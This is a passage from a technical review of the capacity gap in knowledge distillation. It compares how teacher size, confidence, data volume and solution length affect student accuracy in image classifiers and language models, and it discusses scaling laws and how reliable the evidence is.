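| Larger, 4 for the true class and 2 for the others | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.108 |

Cho and Hariharan had considered and rejected a version of this explanation because raising the temperature to 20 did not help their standard ImageNet students. The third row shows why that test is not decisive. A high temperature lowers the probability of the true class, but it also makes the probabilities of the wrong classes more similar. The factor of $T^2$ in the loss offsets part of this. One of their own results also hints that the explanation may be right. When they used a temperature of 20 and stopped using the teacher partway through training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 teachers gave equally good students, at 71.00%.

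Li and colleagues tested both halves of their claim on CIFAR-100. For each of five classes, they used the teachers' average outputs to rank four related classes by similarity, such as oak, willow, pine and palm for "maple". The average rank correlation with these orders, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.64, 0.66 and 0.65 for three teachers of increasing size, so size made little difference. The standard deviation of the wrong-class probabilities fell from 0.025 to 0.010 and then 0.008 as teacher size increased. Because the orders came from the teachers themselves, the correlations show that the teachers agree with one another, but not whether the orders are correct. Teachers can agree less on individual images. In a set of bird photographs, two teachers had the same top three classes on only 21.6% of the training images.

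Their correction gives the true class a higher temperature than the wrong classes, as in the last row of the table. The most elaborate version picks a temperature for each image from a short list, choosing the one that spreads the wrong-class probabilities most, and adds 1 to it for the true class. Li and colleagues tried this with three students on each of four datasets:

| Training | Average student accuracy |
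|---|---|
| No teacher | 60.51% |
| Smaller teacher | 62.50% |
| Larger teacher | 61.56% |
| Larger teacher, corrected | 64.04% |

In all twelve combinations, the larger teacher gave a worse student than the smaller teacher did, but a better one once it was corrected. This consistency is more persuasive than the size of any single difference. The averages compare a corrected large teacher with an uncorrected small one, so part of the gain may arise because the correction improves distillation from teachers of any size. However, Li and colleagues also applied the correction to teachers of different sizes on CIFAR-100, and report that it made the larger ones good teachers again.

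This result counts against explaining the loss by the student's limited capacity alone. With the same teacher and student, changing only the treatment of the teacher's logits raised the student's accuracy by about two and a half points, so the student had room to improve. The result doesn't show whether the student could have matched the teacher's original probabilities, because the correction replaces them with different ones.

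### How the amount of data changes the best teacher

Park, Yeom and Lee (2026) tested a teacher's ranking of the classes separately from the sizes of its scores in *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*. They trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100 with two ResNet-34 teachers, one of normal width (79.7% accurate) and one an eighth as wide (67.4%). They also built hybrid teachers by sorting each teacher's logits and assigning one teacher's values to the classes in the order the other ranked them.

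| Order of classes from | Logit values from | Student, 90% of the data kept | Student, 10% of the data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide teacher | Wide teacher | 78.82% | 46.93% |
| Wide teacher | Narrow teacher | 78.62% | 55.11% |
| Narrow teacher | Wide teacher | 78.97% | 50.75% |
| Narrow teacher | Narrow teacher | 75.33% | 62.49% |

With most of the data, the better teacher's student scored 3.5 points higher than the other teacher's. With half the data, the two teachers were about equally useful. With a tenth, the better teacher's student scored 15.6 points lower, a far larger difference than any in the studies above. The networks never changed, so a fixed limit on what the student can represent cannot explain the reversal.

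With little data, borrowing the narrow teacher's values improved results by 8.2 points, as Li and colleagues' account would predict. Borrowing only its class order improved them by 3.8 points, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that teachers of all sizes rank the classes in nearly the same way. However, the narrow teacher was much smaller than the student, which is not typical of compression.

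Confidence also seems to matter when teachers differ in more than size. In *How to Choose Your Teacher for Fine Grained Image Recognition*, Gosal, Rios and colleagues (2026) ran 1,216 experiments on tasks such as telling apart bird species or car models, to test how well different measures of a teacher predict the student's accuracy. The average absolute rank correlation with student accuracy was 0.52 for the teacher's own accuracy and 0.63 for the ratio of its two highest logits, which they use as a measure of overconfidence. One small student reached an average accuracy of 74.1% with the most accurate teacher for each dataset and 80.1% with teachers chosen by the ratio, compared with 56.0% without a teacher.

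The largest of their eight teachers had the highest ratio, and some of the smallest had the lowest. But the teachers also had different types of architecture, so the experiments do not isolate the effects of size or confidence. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, because adding the same number to every logit changes it without changing the probabilities. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, a 2025 study of models that learn from images paired with text, likewise found that stronger teachers often failed to improve students on ImageNet and on tasks that combine images and text.

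### Effects of a few tenths of a point

Yaşar asked whether the student's size matters more than the teacher's. The first version of the study, summarised in Yaşar's *KD Capacity Gap · Interactive Explorer* (2026), reported that ResNet-34 students gained substantially more from distillation than ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, even when the accuracy gaps between teacher and student were nearly identical (0.57 and 0.56 points). That would suggest that a larger student can learn more from a teacher with the same advantage in accuracy.

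The second version shows the same pattern with smaller effects. It covers four pairs of networks and two methods, one that matches the teacher's probabilities and one that matches the values in the teacher's intermediate layers.

| Teacher and student | Gap between teacher and baseline | Gain from matching probabilities | Gain from matching intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.44 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
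| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 0.50 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-34 | 0.32 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| ResNet-101 to ResNet-34 | 0.33 | +0.06 | +0.21 |

All figures are in percentage points. Taken one at a time, only the last two gains in the right-hand column are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.022. Neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.00625 that Yaşar uses to account for the eight comparisons. Both are measured against the same baseline, so if its five runs happened to score a little low, both gains would look too large. Yaşar calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

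The study provides little evidence on whether a better teacher makes a better student, because its three teachers are almost equally accurate (95.30% to 95.37%). Doubling a teacher's parameters without improving its accuracy made no visible difference to the student.

In the first version, Yaşar blamed a programming error for the weak results of the intermediate-layer method. The error left some weights out of gradient clipping, which caps the size of the signals that adjust the network. Yaşar then reran the faulty and corrected programs under identical conditions and found no detectable difference, because the signals for those weights never came near the cap. Yaşar retracted the claim in the second version.

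Yaşar attributes the larger early gains to choosing settings on the test set. Reporting the best test score from several settings tends to favor a run that happened to do well on those images. Yaşar now chooses settings on separate images and uses the test set only for the final figures. This lowered the baselines by about 0.2 points and cut the largest gain from 0.30 to 0.21 points. For comparison, adapting the networks' first layers to CIFAR's small images added 5.5 to 7.2 points.

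On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.2 points is 20 images. The choice of settings or chance variation between a few runs can create or erase an effect that small, so confirming it takes repeated training and an untouched test set. Cho and Hariharan's ImageNet results do not meet that standard, since the differences between neighbouring teachers are about 0.2 points and Cho and Hariharan report no repeated runs. Their repeated CIFAR-10 runs and Li and colleagues' twelve out of twelve results are better evidence that larger teachers can be worse.

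### Which classes lose accuracy

A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes in individual classes. Zhu and colleagues compared distilled students with same-size baselines class by class, and called a class "undistillable" if distillation made the student worse at it. They tested 26 distillation methods with five pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, and found that usually between 10% and 50% of the classes were undistillable. In one pair, standard distillation improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on 52 of the 100 classes. On ImageNet, 127 of the 1,000 classes lost more than four points.

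These counts overstate the harm somewhat. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and ImageNet has 50, so losing four points on an ImageNet class means getting two more images wrong. Two baselines trained from different random weights would also differ on many classes, and each would do worse than the other on about half of them. In the pair with 52 undistillable classes, the average gain was only about 0.6 points, so chance alone could produce a count near 50.

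Other results are harder to attribute to chance. With a ResNet-20 student, the number of undistillable classes nearly tripled as the teacher grew from ResNet-44 to ResNet-110. Zhu and colleagues also removed the affected classes from the soft-label term during training, so the student learned them mainly from true labels. For the same teacher-student pair, this raised the student's accuracy from 73.1% to 75.5%. They conclude that undistillable classes directly cause the problem with large teachers.

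The classes that lose accuracy in distillation vary with the pair of networks and the distillation method. Only five ImageNet classes, including "missile" and "tub", lost accuracy in all four students trained by one teacher. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found almost no relation between how much accuracy a class lost and how accurate either the teacher or the baseline was on it, so the affected classes were not simply the hard ones.

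Lukasik and colleagues looked instead at the classes on which each model does worst. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 student with a ResNet-34 teacher gained 0.4 points of accuracy on average but lost 2.6 points on its ten worst classes. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell in all six combinations of teacher and student they tried, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. These losses showed no clear trend with the difference in size, and they occurred even when the student was as large as its teacher. A ResNet-18 student lost 3.8 points with a ResNet-18 teacher, but only 1.0 with a ResNet-50.

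They found the likely cause in a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as its rarest. They sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the true one. The student, which had the same architecture, copied this misplaced confidence and was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those groups. Its average accuracy still rose by about two points because it gained on other classes.

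On the balanced CIFAR-100, distillation improved even the worst class, by 3.3 points. This may explain why Zhu and colleagues found no link there between a class's loss and the teacher's accuracy on it. The amplified errors appear when the teacher has too few examples to learn a class well. But rare classes don't always get worse. In an equally uneven version of CIFAR-10, the worst class gained 4.4 points.

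Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people while raising it overall. Lukasik and colleagues distilled random forests (collections of decision trees, not neural networks) that predict from census-style records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but it fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2025) also found that distillation affects classes unevenly, and they urge caution about using distilled models in sensitive applications.

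## Can the loss be predicted for language models?

For language models that learn from a teacher's full probabilities, Busbridge and colleagues found a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to many training runs. It predicts the student's cross-entropy to within about 1% using only the student's size, the amount of text the student trains on, and the teacher's own cross-entropy. The law covers a narrow form of copying, and experiments from 2026 suggest that a teacher's cross-entropy predicts a student's other abilities less accurately.

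### The experiments

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens from the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no true labels and a temperature of 1. The teachers had trained on a different part of C4.

Two checks support this set-up. Any soft-label weight above 0.5 gave nearly the same loss unless the teacher was very weak, and a temperature of 1 was best for students of every size. The image studies described earlier often used higher temperatures. Busbridge and colleagues suspect this is because earlier studies repeated their training data.

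A teacher can be good because it is large or because it trained for a long time, so the experiments had to separate the two effects. In one set, six teachers taught students of many sizes, and each student trained with one of four compute budgets. All six teachers were "compute-optimal", meaning they had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. In another set, the students stayed fixed while the teachers varied, with larger teachers trained on less text. A third set combined ten compute-optimal teachers with students of five sizes and varied how much text the students saw. The fit used 697 distillation runs in total.

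### The formula

The distillation law builds on a simpler one for models trained directly on text. A model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens reaches a cross-entropy of about

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The fitted values are $E=1.220$, $A=3355$, $B=18186$, $\alpha=0.408$, $\beta=0.431$ and $\gamma=0.452$. (Here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the weight on the soft labels.)

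For a student with $N_S$ parameters that trains on $D_S$ tokens under a teacher whose cross-entropy is $L_T$, the law is

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(A'\,N_S^{-\alpha'}+B'\,D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

with $A'=2243$, $B'=24181$, $\alpha'=0.321$, $\beta'=0.637$, $\gamma'=0.764$, $c_0=2.549$, $c_1=522.6$, $f_1=0.090$ and $d_1=1.315$.

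The first term is the teacher's cross-entropy, and everything after it is the student's shortfall, which is a product of three factors:

- The factor $1/L_T^{c_0}$ grows as the teacher improves, so a better teacher is harder to copy.
- The middle factor compares the teacher with $\tilde L_S$, the loss that the student would reach if it trained directly on the same number of tokens. It is close to 0 when the teacher is the weaker learner and close to 1 when the teacher is much the stronger.
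- The last factor falls as the student gets larger or sees more text.

The shortfall becomes substantial once the teacher is moderately better than the student could become by direct training. With the fitted values, the middle factor is 0.11 when the two losses are equal and reaches one half when the teacher's loss is about 10% lower than $\tilde L_S$. Busbridge and colleagues place the changeover in this factor at $L_T/\tilde L_S=d_1$, where the teacher's loss is 31.5% higher than the student could reach alone, but $c_1$ is so large that the factor is already close to zero at that point.

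The amount of text also matters mainly through the middle factor. More text lowers $\tilde L_S$, which makes the student a stronger learner relative to its teacher and shrinks the shortfall. In the example below, the amount of text barely affects the last factor, where the token term is 0.002 and the size term is 4.87.

All the factors in the formula are positive, so it can never predict a lower loss for a student than for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues observed students with lower losses than their teachers when a weak teacher taught a larger model on a limited amount of text. The formula can only approximate these cases by predicting almost equal losses for student and teacher.

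### One student with different teachers

One student in the study has 198 million parameters and trains on 128 billion tokens. Direct training would give it a loss of $\tilde L_S=2.484$. If its teacher has 1.82 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the teacher's loss is $L_T=2.251$, and the three factors are 0.126, 0.475 and 3.353. Their product is 0.201, so the student's predicted loss is $2.251+0.201=2.452$, slightly lower than with direct training.

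The table repeats the calculation for other compute-optimal teachers. Its last row is a hypothetical teacher far better than any of these.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss | Compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 million parameters | 2.789 | 0.000 | 2.789 | 0.305 worse |
| 546 million | 2.515 | 0.026 | 2.541 | 0.057 worse |
| 1.82 billion | 2.251 | 0.201 | 2.452 | 0.032 better |
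| 7.75 billion | 2.004 | 0.464 | 2.468 | 0.016 better |
| Hypothetical | 1.600 | 0.995 | 2.595 | 0.111 worse |

The student copies the weakest teacher almost perfectly, so it inherits that teacher's high loss. The 1.82-billion-parameter teacher is close to the best choice. With larger teachers, the student's shortfall grows faster than the teacher improves, so the student gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap.

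The formula gives a loss of 2.42 for a 546-million-parameter student of the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher, with both trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Busbridge and colleagues measured the same loss for a student and teacher of these sizes.

Replacing the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher with the 7.75-billion-parameter one raises the student's predicted loss by only 0.016. This is less than the 1% error of the fit (about 0.025 here), so the formula alone cannot establish the difference. The measured losses are better evidence, because for some students they fell and then rose as the teacher improved. The divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities rose throughout, so the student matched each better teacher less closely. The large penalty in the last row is an extrapolation that no experiment in the study tested.

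### Teacher size, and when direct training catches up

The formula does not include the teacher's size. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted the students' losses against the teachers' losses, teachers of different sizes and training lengths fell on a single smooth curve. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore produce equally good students if the two teachers have the same loss. This fits the earlier result from the Mapping Problem, where longer training alone could make a teacher worse for its student.

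How useful a teacher is also depends on how much text the student sees. For the same 198-million-parameter student, the formulas give these losses:

| Student's training text | Direct training | 1.82-billion-parameter teacher | 7.75-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 2.789 | 2.597 | 2.544 |
| 128 billion tokens | 2.484 | 2.452 | 2.468 |
| 512 billion tokens | 2.438 | 2.420 | 2.446 |
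| Unlimited | 2.378 | 2.378 | 2.412 |

With little text, both teachers help a great deal, and the stronger one helps more. At 128 billion tokens the order has reversed, and at 512 billion the student would do better with no teacher than with the stronger one. With unlimited text, direct training finds the best function that the small network can represent. Distillation can at best equal that, and only with a well-chosen teacher. (Image-classification research has reached a different conclusion about very long training, a dispute taken up in the section on remedies.)

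Direct training also eventually catches up with distillation when compute is the limit, and larger students need more compute before it does. But distillation also requires compute to train the teacher and to run it on every token the student learns from. Busbridge and colleagues therefore compared several ways of counting the compute used. If the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, distillation reaches many levels of loss with less compute than direct training. If the only goal is one good small model and there is no teacher yet, they recommend using all the compute to train that model directly.

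The compute needed to run the teacher also affects which teacher to train. A smaller teacher trained for longer can match the loss of a larger one and takes less compute to run on each student token. When the compute budget includes both training and running the teacher, the best teacher size grows with the budget until it is slightly larger than the student, and then levels off.

### What the law leaves untested

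The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. In practice, "distillation" of a language model often means training on text the teacher generated, which Busbridge and colleagues did not test. They expect their broader findings to carry over but say they cannot be sure. The coefficients therefore do not apply to a copy made from a chatbot's answers, which the next section covers.

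The experiments also used only one kind of text, from C4, which is poorly suited to developing reasoning ability. Most of the models scored near chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but scores on simpler English tasks followed cross-entropy closely. Some of the longer runs repeated text. A few repetitions have little effect in direct training but might matter more in distillation.

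The law predicts how well a student models text, not how often it agrees with its teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* therefore presents its measurements as a complement to the law. In one setting, widening the student raised its agreement with the teacher's mistakes much faster than its agreement with the teacher's correct answers.

### The "law of capacity gap"

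In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose a simpler rule based on size alone: the best teacher is about 2.5 times as large as its student. They worked with two families of public models, GPT2 (140 million to 1.6 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). They made each student by pruning a teacher (deleting the parts of the network that contribute least), then distilled the teacher into what remained. They trained on 3.9 billion tokens, with a training loss that gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the true next token.

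For a student of fixed size, performance first improved as the teacher grew, then levelled off and fell. The best results came when pruning had removed about 60% of the teacher. With sizes in millions of parameters, the fitted line was

$$\text{best teacher size}\approx 2.498\times\text{student size}-11.498$$

The fit is almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, partly because each student's size is a set fraction of its teacher's. If the same fraction works best for every teacher, the points have to lie on a straight line.

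Zhang and colleagues then made student models with about 3 billion parameters from three LLaMA2 models and trained each on 126 billion tokens. DROP tests reading comprehension, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Teacher | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 28.5 | 22.5 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.8 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| 70 billion | 26.9 | 19.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

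The 7-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student on all four tests, as the rule predicts. But it was the smallest teacher tried, so the experiment cannot show whether an even smaller one would have done better. MMLU questions have four choices, so guessing would score an expected 25%, and all three students scored only slightly higher.

Pruning is a more serious complication. Cutting a 7-billion-parameter model to 3 billion parameters removes a little over half of it, while cutting a 70-billion-parameter model to the same size removes about 96%. The larger teacher's student therefore starts out much more damaged, and some of the apparent capacity gap may be damage that 126 billion tokens of training did not repair.

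Busbridge and colleagues call this rule a special case of their law, in which the teacher loss that produces the best student falls as the student grows. If all the teachers are compute-optimal, each loss corresponds to exactly one teacher size, so a rule about loss is also a rule about size. The size rule fails when teachers of the same size are trained differently. For example, LLaMA3.1-8B and LLaMA2-7B are nearly the same size, but the first was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the second on 2 trillion. A student of LLaMA3.1-8B outscored the student of LLaMA2-7B on every test Zhang and colleagues ran.

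In both laws, the best teacher size grows close to linearly with student size, but the ratios differ. With unlimited student data, Busbridge and colleagues' coefficients give a compute-optimal teacher of about 2.3 billion parameters for a 198-million-parameter student, and about 20 billion for a 1.82-billion-parameter one. Both teachers are roughly 11 times the student's size, which is more than four times the ratio Zhang and colleagues found. In the first table above, the 546-million-parameter teacher is near the size given by Zhang and colleagues' rule, and the student does worse with it than with no teacher.

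Pruning could account for some of this, since it puts large teachers at a disadvantage that they don't have when the student is trained from scratch. The true labels in Zhang and colleagues' loss function would also make a weak teacher less harmful. They acknowledge that their law does not include the amount of data, the mix of data or the distillation technique as factors. The figure of 2.5 is best read as a result for pruned students, and there is little reason to rely on it when training a small model from scratch.

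### Tests and extensions from 2026

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested directly whether a teacher's loss is all that matters. They trained 24 teachers, using four model sizes and six amounts of text, and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. Unlike Busbridge and colleagues, they mixed the teacher's probabilities with the true next tokens and tried six mixing weights for each teacher.

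The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on unseen text of the same kind, regardless of the teacher's size. This was clearest when the teacher's probabilities were weighted heavily. The result supports the distillation law's main finding on a different dataset. On other kinds of text, such as code and legal documents, the relationship depended on the teacher's size. Results on question-answering and reasoning tests were noisier.

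For the teachers that had trained longest, on 300 billion tokens, the student improved on direct training by these percentages:

| Teacher's size | Similar text | Other kinds of text | Question-answering and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 8.0 billion | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

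The first two results columns refer to perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, and the last to accuracy. The largest teacher had by far the lowest loss, but it was less useful on the tests and on other kinds of text than a teacher the same size as the student. Lu and Liu conclude that choosing a teacher by its loss alone is misleading.

The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Average accuracy without a teacher was about 40%, so the difference between relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% is a little over half a percentage point. Lu and Liu also report the best of the six weights separately for each measure, which can exaggerate the gain on a noisy measure. The trend over training length is more convincing. As the 8-billion-parameter teacher's training grew from 30 billion to 300 billion tokens, the gain on the tests shrank from 4.3% to 2.8%, although the teacher kept improving.

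Other researchers have looked for similar laws in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for the tokens in them. Busbridge and colleagues' law concerns a fixed body of text, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, but in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns.

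Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted such a law to mathematics problems. They paired five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all 25 combinations of teacher and student. The teachers had first improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. If $G$ is the student's best accuracy, $G_T$ the teacher's accuracy, and sizes are in billions of parameters, the fitted law is

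$$1-G\approx 0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{\,0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

When the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the values for a teacher of the student's size, because larger teachers brought no consistent additional benefit. When Bao and colleagues fitted the formula without the largest models, it still predicted those models' results to within one percentage point.

The student's error is nearly proportional to the teacher's, but it also depends on the teacher's size. A student makes about 20% more errors when its teacher is twice as large but equally accurate. But size and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated among the fully trained teachers, so this estimate depends on a handful of extra runs with less accurate teachers. Each teacher-student pair was also run only once.

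Their results show the capacity gap more clearly. The 0.5-billion-parameter student's score fell from 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. The 14-billion-parameter student kept improving with larger teachers, from 77.7% to 87.3%.

Two smaller comparisons suggest that the training method can change the outcome. In *SOD (2026)*, which trains small models to use software tools, a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion one under standard on-policy distillation. The student did better with the larger teacher when the method gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable. *Beyond Passive Imitation (2026)* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter student performed about the same with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with a 14-billion one, and suggests that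 the student was too small to use the larger teacher's finer distinctions.

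## Does the loss appear when only generated text is copied?

A student that learns only from text its teacher generated is usually less accurate than the teacher, and smaller students fall further short. On a hard mathematics test, the 1.5-billion-parameter student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 51 percentage points below it, and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 7 points below it. The evidence is more mixed for a capacity gap, where very small students learn more from a weaker teacher or from shorter solutions. This happens sometimes, depending on the task and on how researchers choose the training text.

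People who use a commercial model usually see only its text, not the probabilities behind each token, so text is often all they can copy. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, add that the teacher and student may divide text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not line up even if both are available. The scaling law from the previous section does not cover copying from text alone.

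### Training on a teacher's text

Someone who wants to copy a model's reasoning starts with a set of problems that have known answers. The teacher writes out its reasoning on each one (a "chain of thought") and gives a final answer. The copier usually discards the solutions that end in a wrong answer and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If $w$ is the teacher's text for problem $x$, made up of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the student minimises

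$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(x,w)}\sum_{k}\log P_S(w_k\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the ordinary cross-entropy with the teacher's token in place of the true label. Suppose the teacher gave "so" a probability of 0.6 and "therefore" 0.3, and then wrote "so". The loss treats "so" as the only correct continuation. Many random samples from the teacher would reveal the proportions, but a single solution to each problem does not.

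Training on text also leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. During training, every token follows the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use the student has to continue from what it has written itself. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's text leads to a total cost of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. In that case, reasoning that is twice as long could cost four times as much. (Training on the student's own outputs addresses this problem, and the section on remedies covers it.)

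When only generated text is copied, the student is usually a language model that has already been trained. Fine-tuning can raise or lower its accuracy, so its accuracy before distillation is an important baseline.

### Smaller teachers and shorter solutions

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025; not the Li and colleagues who adjusted the logits of image classifiers) tested ten students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the experiments compared two pairs of teachers.

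The first pair of teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The second pair both had 32 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions, while QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long ones in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. For each pair, Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which left 4,539 problems for the first pair and 5,383 for the second.

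The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests, ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to competitions (AIME 2024).

| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
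| Llama, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Short solutions worked better for every student of up to 3 billion parameters, and long solutions for every student of 7 billion or more. The small teacher worked better only for the three students of 1.5 billion parameters or less.

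The result for length is more secure than the result for teacher size. With long solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 10.7 points lower on the 5,000 MATH test problems and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K, differences far too large to be due to chance. The result for teacher size relies heavily on small tests. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 3.5 points lower on average with the large teacher, but 2.5 of those points came from five problems in the 40-problem AMC test. On MATH, the difference was only 0.9 points. Two other pairs of teachers, from the Gemma and Llama families, changed the average scores of the three smallest students by between −1.8 and +1.1 points.

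Li and colleagues found that a small student trained on long solutions could keep repeating thoughts and fail to stop. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote about 3,400 tokens per answer after training on long solutions and about 580 after training on short ones. Size was only part of the problem, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that small students struggle partly because they know too little about the subject.

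### Were the students better than before?

Li and colleagues compared the students with one another but not with the same models before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that baseline for the six Qwen students, using Li and colleagues' published code and data. Distillation had made the student worse in most combinations of teacher and student. The original study was therefore mostly comparing how much harm different teachers did, and many of these students would have performed best without distillation.

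It is still unclear why the students got worse. They had already been trained extensively on instructions and reasoning, so the new text may have displaced useful knowledge, clashed with their usual way of writing, or been worse than the solutions they had learned from before. Training with fewer weight updates did less damage, which suggests that fine-tuning moved the students too far from a good starting point.

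A difference in the number of updates also casts doubt on a remedy that Li and colleagues proposed. They mixed one part long solutions, or solutions from the large teacher, with four parts of the easier kind, and reported higher scores than from either kind alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that the mixed runs made only a tenth as many weight updates as the others. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter student the same number of updates with each dataset, the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as the mixture.

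*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) gives another example of the effect of a student's earlier training. Text from GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on several programming tests but did not do the same for Qwen3-8B. The paper suggests this is because Qwen3-8B had already been trained more thoroughly in reasoning. To avoid overlap between earlier training and the teacher's text, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) uses students that have had no instruction training. This makes the effect of the teacher's text easier to see, but the results are weaker evidence of whether distillation would improve a finished model.

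### A test on tasks where distillation helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which the students had more to learn. From BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles that includes sorting words, closing brackets and tracking objects as people swap them, they chose 15 tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 points above the students' average before distillation. None of the mathematics tests had a gap that large, which is consistent with the poor results on those tests.

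They also stopped filtering the problems across teachers, so each student could learn from every problem its own teacher had solved. Every student was smaller than its teacher, as is usual in distillation. In Li and colleagues' comparison of teacher sizes, the small teacher was smaller than many of its students.

Averaged over the 15 tasks, their results come to:

| Student's size | Before distillation | 14-billion teacher | 72-billion teacher | Short solutions | Long solutions |
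|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3% | 49.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 48.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.9% | 67.2% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| 7 billion | 66.9% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Teacher itself | – | 81.4% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.1% |

(The scores before distillation and the teachers' scores cover all the examples for each task, and the distilled students' scores cover only the two-fifths held back for testing.)

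Distillation now helped a great deal. Only the smallest student did better on average with the smaller teacher. Long solutions were slightly better than short ones at every size.

Results varied more on individual tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues counted a capacity-gap effect when the less capable teacher produced the better student at the smallest student sizes and that advantage shrank or reversed as the student grew. Among tasks where distillation consistently helped, the effect appeared on 8 of 11 when they compared teachers of different sizes, but on only 2 of 10 when they compared short solutions with long ones. When they repeated the size comparison with Gemma teachers, the effect appeared on one task in five.

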